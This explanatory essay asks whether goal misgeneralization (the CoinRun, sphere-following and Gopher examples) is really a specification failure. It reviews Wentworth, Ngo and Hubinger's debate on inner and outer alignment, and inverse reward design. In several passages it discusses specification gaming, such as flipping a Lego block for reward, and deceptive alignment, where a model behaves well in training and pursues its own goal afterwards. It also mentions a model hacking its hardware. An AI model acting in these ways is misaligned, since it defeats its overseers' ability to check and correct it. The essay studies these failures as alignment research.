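# Is goal misgeneralization a specification failure once the training distribution counts as part of the specification?

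## Rewards, training situations and the goal a model learns

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained model keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, even though every reward it received in training was correct. People have discussed the problem informally since at least 2016. Langosco, Koch and colleagues were the first to demonstrate it experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by training agents on simple video games and then rearranging the games.

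The usual account distinguishes goal misgeneralization from a badly written reward, because the designers said what they wanted and the model learned something else. A rival account starts from the fact that designers choose the training situations as well as the reward. If the specification is everything the designers supply to say what they want, then it includes those situations, and the fault lies in the specification.

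### What training optimizes

Both accounts describe reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives a score, and the training method adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The model's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns what it observes into probabilities of actions. The reward function $R$ takes a state, an action and the state that follows, and returns the score as a number.

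Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call one concrete situation, such as a single maze layout, a level, written $\theta$. The value of a policy in a level is the reward it can expect to collect there:

$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A model trains on many levels, and the training distribution $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$ is the list of those levels together with how often each one occurs. The deployment distribution $\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}$ is the corresponding list for the model's use after training. Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average value over the training distribution:

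$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}})=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda^{\text{Train}}}\big[V^R(\pi;\theta)\big]$$

People choose two things in this expression, $R$ and $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$. (They also choose the network and the training algorithm, but those affect which high-scoring policy training finds, not what counts as a high score.) The reward function $R$ can have a value for every possible step, including steps in levels that are never used in training. But a level with probability zero in $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$ adds nothing to the average, so training would go the same way whether the designers wrote the right reward for that level or the wrong one.

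### CoinRun

The standard example is CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game from Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated games for testing how well agents generalize. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else gives any reward. In the training levels that Langosco and colleagues used, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The levels otherwise varied a great deal, so the agent could not succeed by memorizing a few sequences of moves.

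After training, the agent reliably reached the coin. The researchers then put the coin at random reachable places in new levels. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level.

In the notation above, let $\pi_{\text{coin}}$ be a policy that heads for the coin and $\pi_{\text{right}}$ one that heads for the right-hand end by the same route. As long as the coin stands at the right-hand end, the two make the same moves and collect the same reward:

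$$V^R(\pi_{\text{coin}};\Lambda^{\text{Train}})=V^R(\pi_{\text{right}};\Lambda^{\text{Train}})$$

"Reach the right-hand end" is a proxy goal here, meaning that pursuing it earns the same or nearly the same reward in training as pursuing the intended goal, but leads to different behavior in other situations. A level with the coin in the middle is a disambiguating case because the two goals require different moves. The training distribution contained no such level.

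In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and got the same failure. When they made the coin invisible, their agent's average reward hardly changed, which suggests that it picked up coins only by bumping into them on the way. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy blind to coins would. So "run right" describes the learned goal well, but perhaps not perfectly in every training run.

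### Two definitions

An agent that misses the coin might just be incompetent, so any definition of goal misgeneralization needs a way to distinguish incompetence from competent pursuit of the wrong goal. The two 2022 papers do this differently.

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces. On one explanation the trajectory came from an agent, a policy directed at some reward function. On the other it came from a "device", a policy that runs through its moves without optimizing anything. Since nobody knows in advance which reward function or which device to consider, the definition averages over all the candidates, weighting each by a prior probability $\eta$:

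$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and if, on average over its trajectories there,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

The policy scores poorly on the training reward, but its behaviour looks more like pursuing some goal than moving without direction. The same method also gives a probability for each goal the policy might be pursuing.

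The researchers tested this on a small grid where they could compute both sums. One policy had learned to reach a goal square. When they moved the square, the policy still went to the old location, and the negative log-probability of its path was 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture (a lower number means a better explanation). Another policy had memorized a path and got stuck when they moved its starting point. Its figures were 72 and 69, slightly favouring the device mixture. The definition classified both cases correctly. The researchers concede that it is hard to use on anything larger, because the sums become intractable and nobody has a good prior over goals. For CoinRun they relied on watching what the agent did.

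Shah and colleagues wanted a definition for any learning system, not only reinforcement learning. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a changed prompt or brief further training, gets it to do the task well there. They call its behaviour consistent with a goal if it already does well at that goal with no tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in the new setting,

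- the model is capable of the intended goal,
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The first condition of the later definition has no counterpart in the earlier one. Suppose the CoinRun coin were on a ledge that the agent could not learn to reach without extensive retraining, and the agent ran right as usual. The earlier definition would count this as goal misgeneralization, because reward is low and the running is plainly directed, while the later one would count it as a failure of capability. Both definitions describe behaviour and do not require the model to represent a goal or to want anything.

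Shah and colleagues' running example is an agent that other researchers at DeepMind built for a different purpose. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that it does not know at the start. It gets a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one, and it can observe the rewards it has received. In training, an expert bot often accompanied the agent and visited the spheres in the right order. The agent got no reward for following the bot in itself, although a side task in training had it predict where the bot was. It learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot left.

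The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent steered skillfully around the obstacles but followed the anti-expert from sphere to sphere and received repeated penalties, even though its own observations contained evidence of the mistake.

They contrast this with a second test in which they flipped the agent's view upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. No sensible goal fits that behaviour, so it is a failure of capability rather than of goal. It also loses less reward, since an idle or random agent usually ends an episode with a reward of 0 or 1, while an agent that competently follows the anti-expert ends far below zero.

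The same pattern can appear without reinforcement learning. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating an expression. Each expression had two unknown variables, so evaluating it required asking for their values. When the expression had no unknowns, Gopher still produced a question ("What's 6?"). Always asking at least one question was consistent with all ten examples.

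Both definitions use the training reward as the measure of the intended goal, in the new situation as well as the old. Langosco and colleagues call $R$ the intended objective. This works for CoinRun, where the coin should clearly be worth 10 wherever it is. But "the reward was correct" then covers two different things, the rewards the agent received and the rewards the function would have assigned in levels the agent never saw.

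### When the reward itself is wrong

The usual account pairs goal misgeneralization with another failure, specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of the paper's examples, designers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's underside, which stacking would raise. The agent turned the red block upside down, which also raised its underside and earned the reward without stacking anything.

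Shah and colleagues distinguish the two failures using three kinds of objective from a 2018 essay by Ortega, Maini and DeepMind's safety team. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind. The design objective is their attempt to write that down, which they use to build the system. The revealed objective is what best describes the finished system's behavior.

| Case | Ideal objective | Design objective | Revealed objective |
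|---|---|---|---|
| Lego stacking | Red block on top of blue block | Height of the red block's underside | Get the underside high, by flipping the block |
| CoinRun, coin moved | Collect the coin | 10 for touching the coin | Reach the right-hand end |
| Spheres, with anti-expert | Visit the spheres in the right order | Reward for a correct sphere, penalty for a wrong one | Follow the partner |

The design differs from the ideal in the Lego blocks case, while in the other two cases the design matches the ideal but the behaviour differs from the design.

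Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization "a distinct problem" from reward misspecification. Their test is how the model scores on the reward function it was trained with: high if it is exploiting a bad reward function, low if it has misgeneralized. They had earlier used the term "objective robustness failure", and took the name "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and his co-authors partly to keep readers from confusing the two problems. They acknowledge that the failures can look alike, since a designer may specify a proxy that works in training and fails elsewhere.

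Shah and colleagues make the same distinction, but add that the feedback in goal misgeneralization was "underspecified", meaning that it was not incorrect but several goals fit all of it. A misspecification rewards something unwanted or penalizes something wanted, whereas an underspecification leaves open a point on which the goals differ. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example of underspecification in which an agent is trained to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels that are always right. The agent could fit those labels by learning to predict either the truth or what a human engineer would say, and these differ on code written to fool the engineer.

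Later work has kept this separation. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization as two ways an agent can become misaligned, either alone or together. They count the CoinRun goal as correctly specified, because collecting the coin always earns the reward and nothing else does.

### The reduction claim

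That last description is true of $R$. It may not be true of everything the CoinRun designers supplied, because they also supplied $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$. Shah and colleagues write the training score as $s(f_\theta,\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}})$, a function of both the model and the training data. If "the objective actually used to build the system" means that whole expression, the CoinRun row of the table changes. "Collect the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" now score the same on the design objective, and the gap moves to the left, between what the designers wanted and what they asked for.

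John Wentworth had already made this argument in 2020 in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*. Outer alignment is, roughly, whether the training objective matches what people want, and inner alignment is whether the trained model pursues that objective. Wentworth takes the objective to be the expected reward over the training distribution. He concludes that if any system could score well on that objective but do badly in deployment, the objective did not match what people wanted, provided that training found a best-scoring policy.

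Applied to the cases above, this yields the reduction claim that goal misgeneralization is just a specification failure once the training distribution counts as part of the specification. The claim depends heavily on what a specification includes, and researchers have never used the term uniformly. Krakovna and her co-authors, for example, counted the choice of training environment as part of the specification.

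The answer bears on how engineers diagnose a failure and what they fix. An engineer who watches an agent run past the coin can suspect the reward code, the choice of levels, or the learner's tendency to settle on "right" when "coin" would have fitted as well. Calling the result a "specification failure" is not enough to identify which to examine. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, separates specification from generalization because their technical solutions tend to look very different. In CoinRun, however, moving some of the coins in training worked without any change to the reward. Wentworth could call that a correction to the objective, and Langosco and colleagues call it a more diverse training distribution, but the engineer builds the same levels either way. The choice of description could start to matter when adding levels does not help, or when nobody knows which levels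 to add.

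## The argument that every such failure is a specification failure

The proof that Wentworth gives for his claim takes only a few lines. Write $\Pi^*$ for the set of policies that collect the most expected reward over the training distribution:

$$\Pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}})$$

Wentworth calls the objective outer aligned if the optimal policy is aligned with what people want. Several policies can tie for optimal, as they do in CoinRun, so it is safer to use the set $\Pi^*$ of all optimal policies and require that every policy in it be aligned. Now suppose that training produces a policy $\hat\pi$ that behaves badly in deployment.

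- If $\hat\pi$ is in $\Pi^*$, then a badly behaved policy gets the highest possible score, and the objective is not outer aligned.
- If $\hat\pi$ is not in $\Pi^*$, then some other policy scores higher and the training method failed to find it.

A policy either maximizes the objective or does not. If the objective is outer-aligned, every policy that maximizes it behaves well, so all bad behaviour comes from imperfect optimization. Imperfect optimization does not show that the objective was good, because an optimizer can also fall short of the maximum of a bad objective. The argument is valid, but it relies on a controversial definition, which makes the choice of training situations part of the objective.

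### Birth control, masturbation and deception

Wentworth illustrates the two cases with natural selection, which he treats as a training process. Our ancestors' environment is the training environment, the modern world is deployment, and reproductive fitness is the score.

Wentworth counts birth control as an outer failure because fitness in the ancestral environment and fitness in the modern one are different objectives. Contraceptive pills did not exist in the ancestral environment, so a willingness to use them did not reduce how many children our ancestors had. Even perfect optimization for ancestral fitness could have left that willingness in place. Masturbation, however, was possible all along, and he presumes that it wasted a little reproductive effort. Humans with the highest possible ancestral fitness probably would not do it. It persists because natural selection optimizes imperfectly,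 which makes it an inner failure.

One commenter, who admitted to guessing, suggested that getting rid of old sperm might make later conceptions healthier, in which case masturbation was never a failure. Wentworth's verdict depends on how a behaviour scored in training, not on what goes on inside the organism. He makes the same point with a virus that spreads well among the rodents of one Pacific island but badly on the mainland. The virus has no goals, yet it fails in the new environment in the same way.

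Birth control is the example that resembles CoinRun, because neither the pill nor a level with the coin in the middle existed during selection.

The argument also covers deceptive alignment, in which a model recognizes that it is in training, behaves as its trainers want until deployment, and then pursues its own goal. Wentworth says that if such a model gets the top score in training, the objective has rewarded something people do not want, which is an outer alignment failure. If the model instead scored below the maximum and survived by exploiting a weakness in the training method, he regards that as the true inner alignment problem. His biological example is a gene variant that raises its own chance of being inherited, so it can spread even if it makes the organism somewhat less fit.

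### Doing well and doing best

Wentworth states his premise in two ways that are not equivalent. In the informal argument, all systems that do *well* in training must do well in deployment. In the proof, the requirement covers only systems that do *as well as possible* in training. Let $V^*$ be the highest achievable training value and $\varepsilon$ a shortfall that one is willing to overlook. Both versions then have the form

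$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}})\ge V^*-\varepsilon\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;\pi\text{ behaves well in deployment}\qquad\text{for all }\pi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is zero in the proof and positive in the informal argument. A positive $\varepsilon$ is harder to satisfy because it covers more policies, including some that misbehave in situations too rare to affect the average much.

The difference matters when we apply the argument to a real agent. Probably no CoinRun agent has ever collected exactly the maximum reward, since agents occasionally hit an enemy or take a slow route. On a strict reading of the proof, then, the agent that ran past the coin was not in $\Pi^*$, and its failure was a failure of optimization. This diagnosis seems wrong, because an agent that never hit an enemy and always took the fastest route could still run past a moved coin.

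The informal version, on which the objective was not outer aligned because the agent did well in training and badly afterwards, avoids this problem. The proof leads to the same verdict if we set aside the agent that training produced and consider what else is in $\Pi^*$. If $\pi_{\text{coin}}$ is the best possible coin-seeking policy, $\pi_{\text{right}}$ ties with it and is also in $\Pi^*$, so CoinRun's objective is not outer aligned in Wentworth's sense.

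### All optimal policies, or only some

That verdict depends on the word "all", because $\pi_{\text{coin}}$ is also in $\Pi^*$ and does exactly what the designers wanted.

Wentworth made the quantifier explicit in a follow-up post, *Confucianism in AI Alignment* (2020). He writes that, for all possible settings of a model's parameters, the training objective should give a high value only if the model would perform well in practice. He compares training to a company picking its managers by their results in exercises and tests. Even if no candidate tries to game the tests, some have habits that happen to exploit the loopholes, and the company will tend to promote them. Likewise, if a scheming agent can get the top score, so can a non-scheming agent that happens to behave the same way. Wentworth considers this the substantive part of his argument, and it does not depend on anyone's definition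 of outer alignment.

But "all" is extremely demanding. Take any policy $\pi^*$ in $\Pi^*$ and change what it does in situations that never occur in training:

$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\pi^*(a\mid s)&\text{if }s\text{ can occur in training}\\[2pt]\text{anything at all}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The two policies have the same training value, so $\pi'$ is also in $\Pi^*$, however badly it behaves elsewhere. The objective fails if deployment includes even one situation that the model can tell apart from everything in training and in which some possible action would be bad.

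A commenter on *Confucianism in AI Alignment* describes a self-driving car trained in a very good simulator with small rendering flaws, such as puddle splashes in which every drop is a perfect sphere. These flaws should not matter for avoiding lamp posts. Yet one possible agent drives safely in the simulator but dangerously on a real road, and another drives safely in both. The commenter concludes that part of the design has to favour some policies over others independently of the training data.

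Under Wentworth's original post, another commenter describes a case where every training input has a 0 added and every deployment input has a 1. "Be aligned" then turns into "be aligned during training", which the commenter counts as an outer alignment failure. When someone raised a similar case under the follow-up, Wentworth found it less trivial than it looked. He thought a system has no reason to use a digit that never changes in training unless it has worked out that it is in training. This is sensible, but it concerns which member of $\Pi^*$ a learner is likely to end up with, and the "all" requirement does not depend on likelihood.

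A commenter on the original post thought it "pretty much impossible" to find an objective that meets the requirement, and proposed a weaker requirement, that *some* optimal policy be aligned. A failure is then outer if training generally cannot end with an aligned model, and inner if an aligned model is among the optimal ones but the training data push towards a misaligned one. CoinRun's reward meets the weaker requirement because $\pi_{\text{coin}}$ is both optimal and aligned. The reward for the Lego blocks fails it if flipping the red block yields reward sooner than stacking it, because then no stacking policy is optimal.

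This seems closer to what people usually mean by a bad reward, but it is too lenient if "optimal" refers only to the training levels. Suppose the CoinRun designers had mistakenly given 10 points for reaching the right-hand end of the level. Because the coin was always at that end, the mistaken reward would have given points in the same circumstances as the real one. $\Pi^*$ would have been the same set, with $\pi_{\text{coin}}$ still in it, so the mistaken reward would have passed.

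The commenter's example shows the same difficulty. All the exit doors in a set of training mazes are red, while some doors elsewhere are blue. The commenter rejects a reward for reaching red objects and accepts a reward for reaching the exit. But if the exits are the only red objects in the training mazes, the two rewards have the same optimal policies there. They differ only in the rewards they would assign in mazes outside training. So a test based only on $\Pi^*$ cannot distinguish a correct reward from an incorrect one that agrees with it throughout training, whether the test uses "all" or "some".

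### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought that Wentworth's definition was far too broad. Training environments are never identical to deployment, and nobody can simulate every dangerous behaviour in advance, so any misbehaviour that first appears in deployment would count as an outer alignment failure. Misbehaviour that appeared in training and survived might count too, since one could always say that the training data contained too few such cases. Ngo argued that, in practice, every problem becomes an outer alignment problem. He was especially concerned about AI systems gaining access to capabilities they did not have in training, which he thought would happen in almost all plausible threat scenarios.

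Wentworth replied that the two environments need not be identical, but that the architecture must be robust to the kinds of shift people care about. He mentioned causal structure learning, a family of methods for learning what causes what, so that predictions still hold when conditions change.

An architecture limits which policies a model can represent. If no setting of the parameters yields a policy that drives well in the simulator and badly on the road, then $\Pi^*$ in the construction above contains no such policy, and an objective can satisfy "all". This is a good answer to the charge of impossibility, but it relies on the architecture, which is part of neither the reward function nor the training distribution. Anyone who uses Wentworth's reply to defend the reduction claim therefore has to count the architecture as part of the specification too.

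Ngo offered his own definitions, under which bad behaviour is an outer problem if the training reward function, or a natural generalization of it, would have rewarded the behaviour highly. It is an inner problem if the model is an optimizer and deliberately chose the behaviour to further its goals. Otherwise it is a robustness problem, not an alignment problem. Wentworth tried to apply his argument to these definitions too, arguing that either the reward function rewards the bad behaviour highly and outer alignment failed, or it does not and training failed to optimize.

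The second half of this does not follow. Running past a coin in the middle of a level earns nothing under CoinRun's reward function, but a training method that achieved the maximum reward on the training levels could still produce an agent that does it. This counts as a failure to optimize only if the training method is judged on levels outside the training set.

Ngo eventually suggested that he and Wentworth meant different things by outer alignment. Wentworth was treating it as the choice of an objective function plus an environment, while Ngo meant the choice of function alone. Ngo quoted Paul Christiano, Vladimir Mikulik and Evan Hubinger, who had all described inner misalignment as something that can happen to a policy that performs well in training. Wentworth answered that he had taken his definition from Hubinger, one of the people who introduced the inner/outer distinction, and that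 it contained an expectation whose meaning was clear in context. Hubinger then said he had meant an expectation over all data, not just the training data.

Much of the dispute is therefore about which distribution belongs after the semicolon in $V^R(\pi;\,\cdot\,)$. Hubinger's short definitions allowed both readings. One of these definitions, quoted in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, requires all models that perform optimally on a loss function to be aligned, and does not mention data.

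### Hubinger's definition

Hubinger gave a fuller version in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020). He calls an objective function outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are intent aligned, meaning roughly that what they are trying to do is acceptable to people. He uses "infinite data" to mean that the model does as well as possible on every data point it ever encounters, in deployment as well as in training. For reinforcement learning, he requires the model to have the optimal policy for the environment it actually experiences.

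Hubinger keeps the word "all" but applies it to a smaller set of policies. The set no longer includes $\pi_{\text{right}}$, because that policy loses reward when a level has its coin in the middle. The table compares the definitions on CoinRun's actual reward and on the imaginary mistake.

| Requirement | 10 for touching the coin | 10 for reaching the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| All policies that are optimal on the training levels are aligned (Wentworth) | Fails | Fails |
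| Some policy that is optimal on the training levels is aligned (the commenter's test, on training levels only) | Passes | Passes |
| All policies that are optimal in training and deployment are aligned (Hubinger) | Passes | Fails |

Only Hubinger's definition separates the correct reward from the incorrect one, because it includes levels that never appeared in training. For the same reason, a reward can meet the definition even though training on it produces an agent that runs past the coin. One commenter objected that arguing a reward is outer aligned would then require considering every situation that could come up. The commenter preferred to ask whether the reward encourages good behaviour on the training distribution, which people can check, and to leave the remaining situations to inner alignment.

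Hubinger and Wentworth reach opposite conclusions about deceptive alignment. Hubinger says deception is never an outer alignment failure. He argues that a deceptive model has to misbehave on some data point, so if the data include every situation, it loses reward there and is not optimal. He classifies deception as an inner alignment failure or, if the model is not an optimizer, as a failure of what he calls objective robustness. Wentworth considers only the training data, on which a deceptive model can be perfect, so he attributes the failure to the objective.

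Another commenter noticed a gap in Hubinger's reasoning, which is that a model might produce the correct output for every input while its computation hacks the machine it runs on. Hubinger's solution was to count such side effects as part of the output. With that adjustment, each man's verdict follows from his own definition. Their disagreement does not show how likely training is to produce a deceptive model or how to prevent that.

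### The medical scans

Wentworth doubted that unlimited data would eliminate generalization problems. A training method that maximizes average performance will sacrifice performance on rare inputs to do better on common ones, so it matters how often the model sees each input, not just whether it does. The optimal strategy may differ depending on whether 25% or 98% of the data come from the training distribution. Hubinger replied that the mix should not matter in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. He was asking for perfect performance, which requires getting every example right, however rare.

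Wentworth's counterexample is a model that learns to predict from MRI scans whether patients have cancer. In a finite data set, the same scan will probably never occur twice, so a model could in principle get every case right. In an infinite data set, scans would repeat, and some patients with identical scans would have cancer while others would not, because a scan does not contain enough information to distinguish them. The model would then have to predict whichever outcome is more frequent for that scan.

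To put made-up numbers on this, suppose that 30% of the training patients with a certain scan have cancer, compared with 60% of the deployment patients, and that the scan is equally common in both groups. If a share $q$ of the data comes from the training distribution and the rest from deployment, the proportion of patients with that scan who have cancer is

$$0.3\,q+0.6\,(1-q)$$

At $q=0.25$ this is 52.5%, and the best single answer is "cancer". At $q=0.98$ it is 30.6%, and the best answer is "no cancer". Both data sets cover every input and every label is correct, but the optimal models give different answers.

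Wentworth added that real models have inductive biases that make them treat many different scans alike, so the conflict also arises between scans that are merely similar. Hubinger responded that he *wanted* a definition of outer alignment that leaves generalization out. Wentworth thought such a definition should still work in the situations where generalization goes wrong.

The obvious fix is to require optimal performance on the deployment distribution, with inputs weighted by how often they occur there. Wentworth suggested this himself, and it is close to what Hubinger had said about reinforcement learning. Wentworth accepted the resulting definition as valid, but still saw no point in calling a problem "inner alignment" when it need not involve an inner optimizer.

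The medical example changes little for CoinRun. An agent that can see where the coin is can make the right move in every level, whatever the mix of levels, so a perfect optimizer never has to do worse in one level to do better in another. Frequencies matter when the same observation requires different actions on different occasions, or when optimization is imperfect.

### What the restated result keeps

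After the discussion, Wentworth added an update to his post. He conceded that Ngo and Hubinger's way of dividing the problem was reasonable, though he found the names misleading, and he restated his result:

$$\text{outer alignment}+\text{no generalization error}+\text{full optimization}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{alignment}$$

Full optimization means that the trained policy gets the top score in training. If there is no generalization error, a policy that does well in training also earns high reward in deployment. And if the reward function is outer aligned in the narrower sense, a policy that earns high reward in deployment is one that people want. (In the comments Wentworth phrases this last condition as good policies getting high reward. The proof needs the converse, that *only* good policies get high reward.)

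CoinRun's reward is correct wherever the coin is, so outer alignment holds. Full optimization would not have helped, because $\pi_{\text{right}}$ already gets the top score on the training levels. The failure was in how the goal generalized, not the skills. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* leads to much the same conclusion. In it, Hubinger separates objective robustness, which concerns the goal that a model's behaviour reveals, from capability robustness, which concerns how well the model pursues that goal in new situations. The CoinRun agent lacks objective robustness but largely has capability robustness.

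The restated result therefore does not establish the reduction claim. Wentworth originally used "outer alignment" to mean both a correct reward function and the absence of generalization error. One can still call that combination "the specification", but its two parts can fail separately. The reward was wrong in the Lego blocks example, while generalization failed in CoinRun.

A weaker claim holds under either set of definitions. If a policy gets the top training score and then misbehaves in deployment, the reward function and the training situations together did not rule out the misbehavior, and further optimization for the same score is not guaranteed to remove it. This is true whether or not the model contains an inner optimizer. By this claim, in terms of the distinction between misspecification and underspecification, CoinRun's objective was underspecified. The claim does not explain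 why the agent learned $\pi_{\text{right}}$ rather than $\pi_{\text{coin}}$, which had the same score.

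## What counts as the specification, and the verdict each answer gives

CoinRun's designers wrote a reward function and chose training levels, and training produced a record of rewards. "Specification" could refer to any of the three.

- On the *reward reading*, the specification is the function $R$ over every step that could possibly occur, including steps in levels that nobody has built. Langosco and colleagues use the word this way and so, more or less, does Hubinger.
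- On the *objective reading*, it is the quantity that training maximizes, $V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}})$, which merges the reward function with the training distribution. This is Wentworth's reading.
- On the *feedback reading*, it is only the rewards that the model actually received. Shah and colleagues note that for many reinforcement learning methods this is a list of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$, each giving a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

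The objective and the feedback can differ because a training distribution may include levels so rare that the agent never encounters them in training, or routes that it never tries. This difference hardly matters in CoinRun.

### One agent and two rewards

Call CoinRun's actual reward $R_A$, and call the mistaken one imagined earlier, 10 for reaching the right-hand end, $R_B$. To make the comparison exact, let $R_B$ pay at the spot beside the end wall where the coin stands in all the original levels, and let the episode end there. Then on every step that can occur in those levels,

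$$R_A(s,a,s')=R_B(s,a,s').$$

If we train one agent with each reward, using the same levels, network, algorithm and random seed, the two runs produce agents with identical parameters. The agents start with the same parameters, so they make the same first moves. Those moves earn the same rewards, so the algorithm makes the same first adjustment to both, and this continues until training ends.

When someone moves the coin to the middle of a level, this agent runs past it to the end. It scores 0 under $R_A$ and 10 under $R_B$. Under Langosco and colleagues' test, a low score on the training reward means goal misgeneralization and a high score means misspecification. The label therefore depends on which reward the designers wrote, even though the agent, its training history and its behaviour are identical. Someone with only the trained network and the training logs could not tell which label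 was right.

In 2023 Rohin Shah, who co-led DeepMind's work on goal misgeneralization, published an essay about classifying such failures. A commenter objected to this kind of test, arguing that a reward the model never received cannot have influenced it, so it makes no sense to classify the model's failures by that reward. Shah agreed that this was a good reason for scepticism.

The objection helps the reduction claim. If a diagnosis should identify what made the agent turn out as it did, both runs should get the same diagnosis, and the designers contributed to both failures by supplying levels with the coin always in one place. But the objection does not settle whether both runs were specification failures or failures to generalize from feedback that was correct for the levels it covered.

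The specification can also include the training distribution and still distinguish $R_A$ from $R_B$. If the specification is the pair $(R,\Lambda^{\text{Train}})$, then the designers who wrote $R_A$ got one part right and those who wrote $R_B$ got neither right. The difference disappears only when we average the reward over the training levels. Someone who defines the specification as this pair can still say that it was at fault in CoinRun, but then has to say which part was.

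### What the unused rewards are still good for

The two rewards diverge once the agent leaves the original levels. Suppose it is deployed where coins can appear anywhere, and an engineer keeps computing the reward. The average falls sharply under $R_A$, because the agent now gets a coin only when it happens to bump into one, but stays the same under $R_B$. Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring models in deployment to catch goal misgeneralization early, but logging $R_B$ would not catch it here. Someone would have to watch the agent and notice the coins it left behind.

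Suppose the engineer trains the agent further on levels with the coin in the middle. $R_A$ gives no reward for running past the coin, so training pushes the agent towards it. $R_B$ gives the full 10 for running past it, so training reinforces the habit the engineer added the levels to break. An engineer with $R_B$ has to correct the reward before more varied levels can help.

The commenter is right about the existing agent, because the reward on the new levels has had no effect on it. But that reward becomes feedback as soon as someone trains on those levels, so whether the reward function is correct there matters a good deal to an engineer deciding what to do next.

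### A robot that meets lava

In CoinRun the reward stays correct outside training, but the agent fails to pursue it. A reward can also become wrong outside training while the agent continues to pursue it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She writes her reward expecting the robot to meet only grass and dirt. The robot later comes to lava, which her reward does not penalize, and drives straight through it.

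Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a misspecified reward. Yet in every environment Alice had considered, her reward led to the behaviour she wanted, and a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour. As in CoinRun, the training environment lacked the case where the two rewards would have led to different behaviour.

One difference between the lava and coin examples is that Alice's robot still uses its reward function after training, to calculate the reward for each route it might take, while a trained CoinRun agent acts without its reward function. The value the function happens to give lava therefore affects where the robot goes, even though it made no difference in training. The commenter's argument about unused rewards applies to trained policies but not to planners like Alice's robot.

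The paper's remedy is to treat the reward that Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, and to interpret it in light of the environment she wrote it for. Let $\phi(\xi)$ list the features of a route $\xi$, for example how many squares of each terrain it crosses. A reward gives each feature a weight, and the route earns $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, the weighted sum. Write $\tilde w$ for the weights Alice stated, $w^*$ for the weights that express what she really wants, and $\tilde M$ for the training environment. The central assumption is that designers tend to state rewards that produce truly good behaviour *in training*:

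$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\!\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid \xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)$ is the probability that a robot with the stated reward takes route $\xi$ in training, and $\beta$ expresses how good Alice is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability that some candidate weights $w$ are the true ones:

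$$P(w^*=w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

The vector $\tilde\phi$ holds the average features of the robot's routes in training, $P(w)$ is the prior probability of the weights, and $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have stated.

Because the training environment contains no lava, the entry for lava is zero in $\tilde\phi$ and for every other reward in the sum $\tilde Z(w)$. The true weight on lava is always multiplied by zero, so weights of −100, 0 and +100 explain Alice's choice equally well. Her reward gives the robot evidence about grass but not about lava, so the robot's beliefs about lava don't change.

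The same calculation works for CoinRun, with one weight for "touches the coin" and another for "reaches the right-hand end". In the original levels a successful run does both and an unsuccessful run does neither, so only the sum of the two weights affects the result. $R_A$ has weights of 10 and 0 and $R_B$ has weights of 0 and 10, so a system that reasoned in this way would draw the same conclusions from either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a stated reward as "merely a statement about what behavior is good in the training environment", which is very close to the objective reading.

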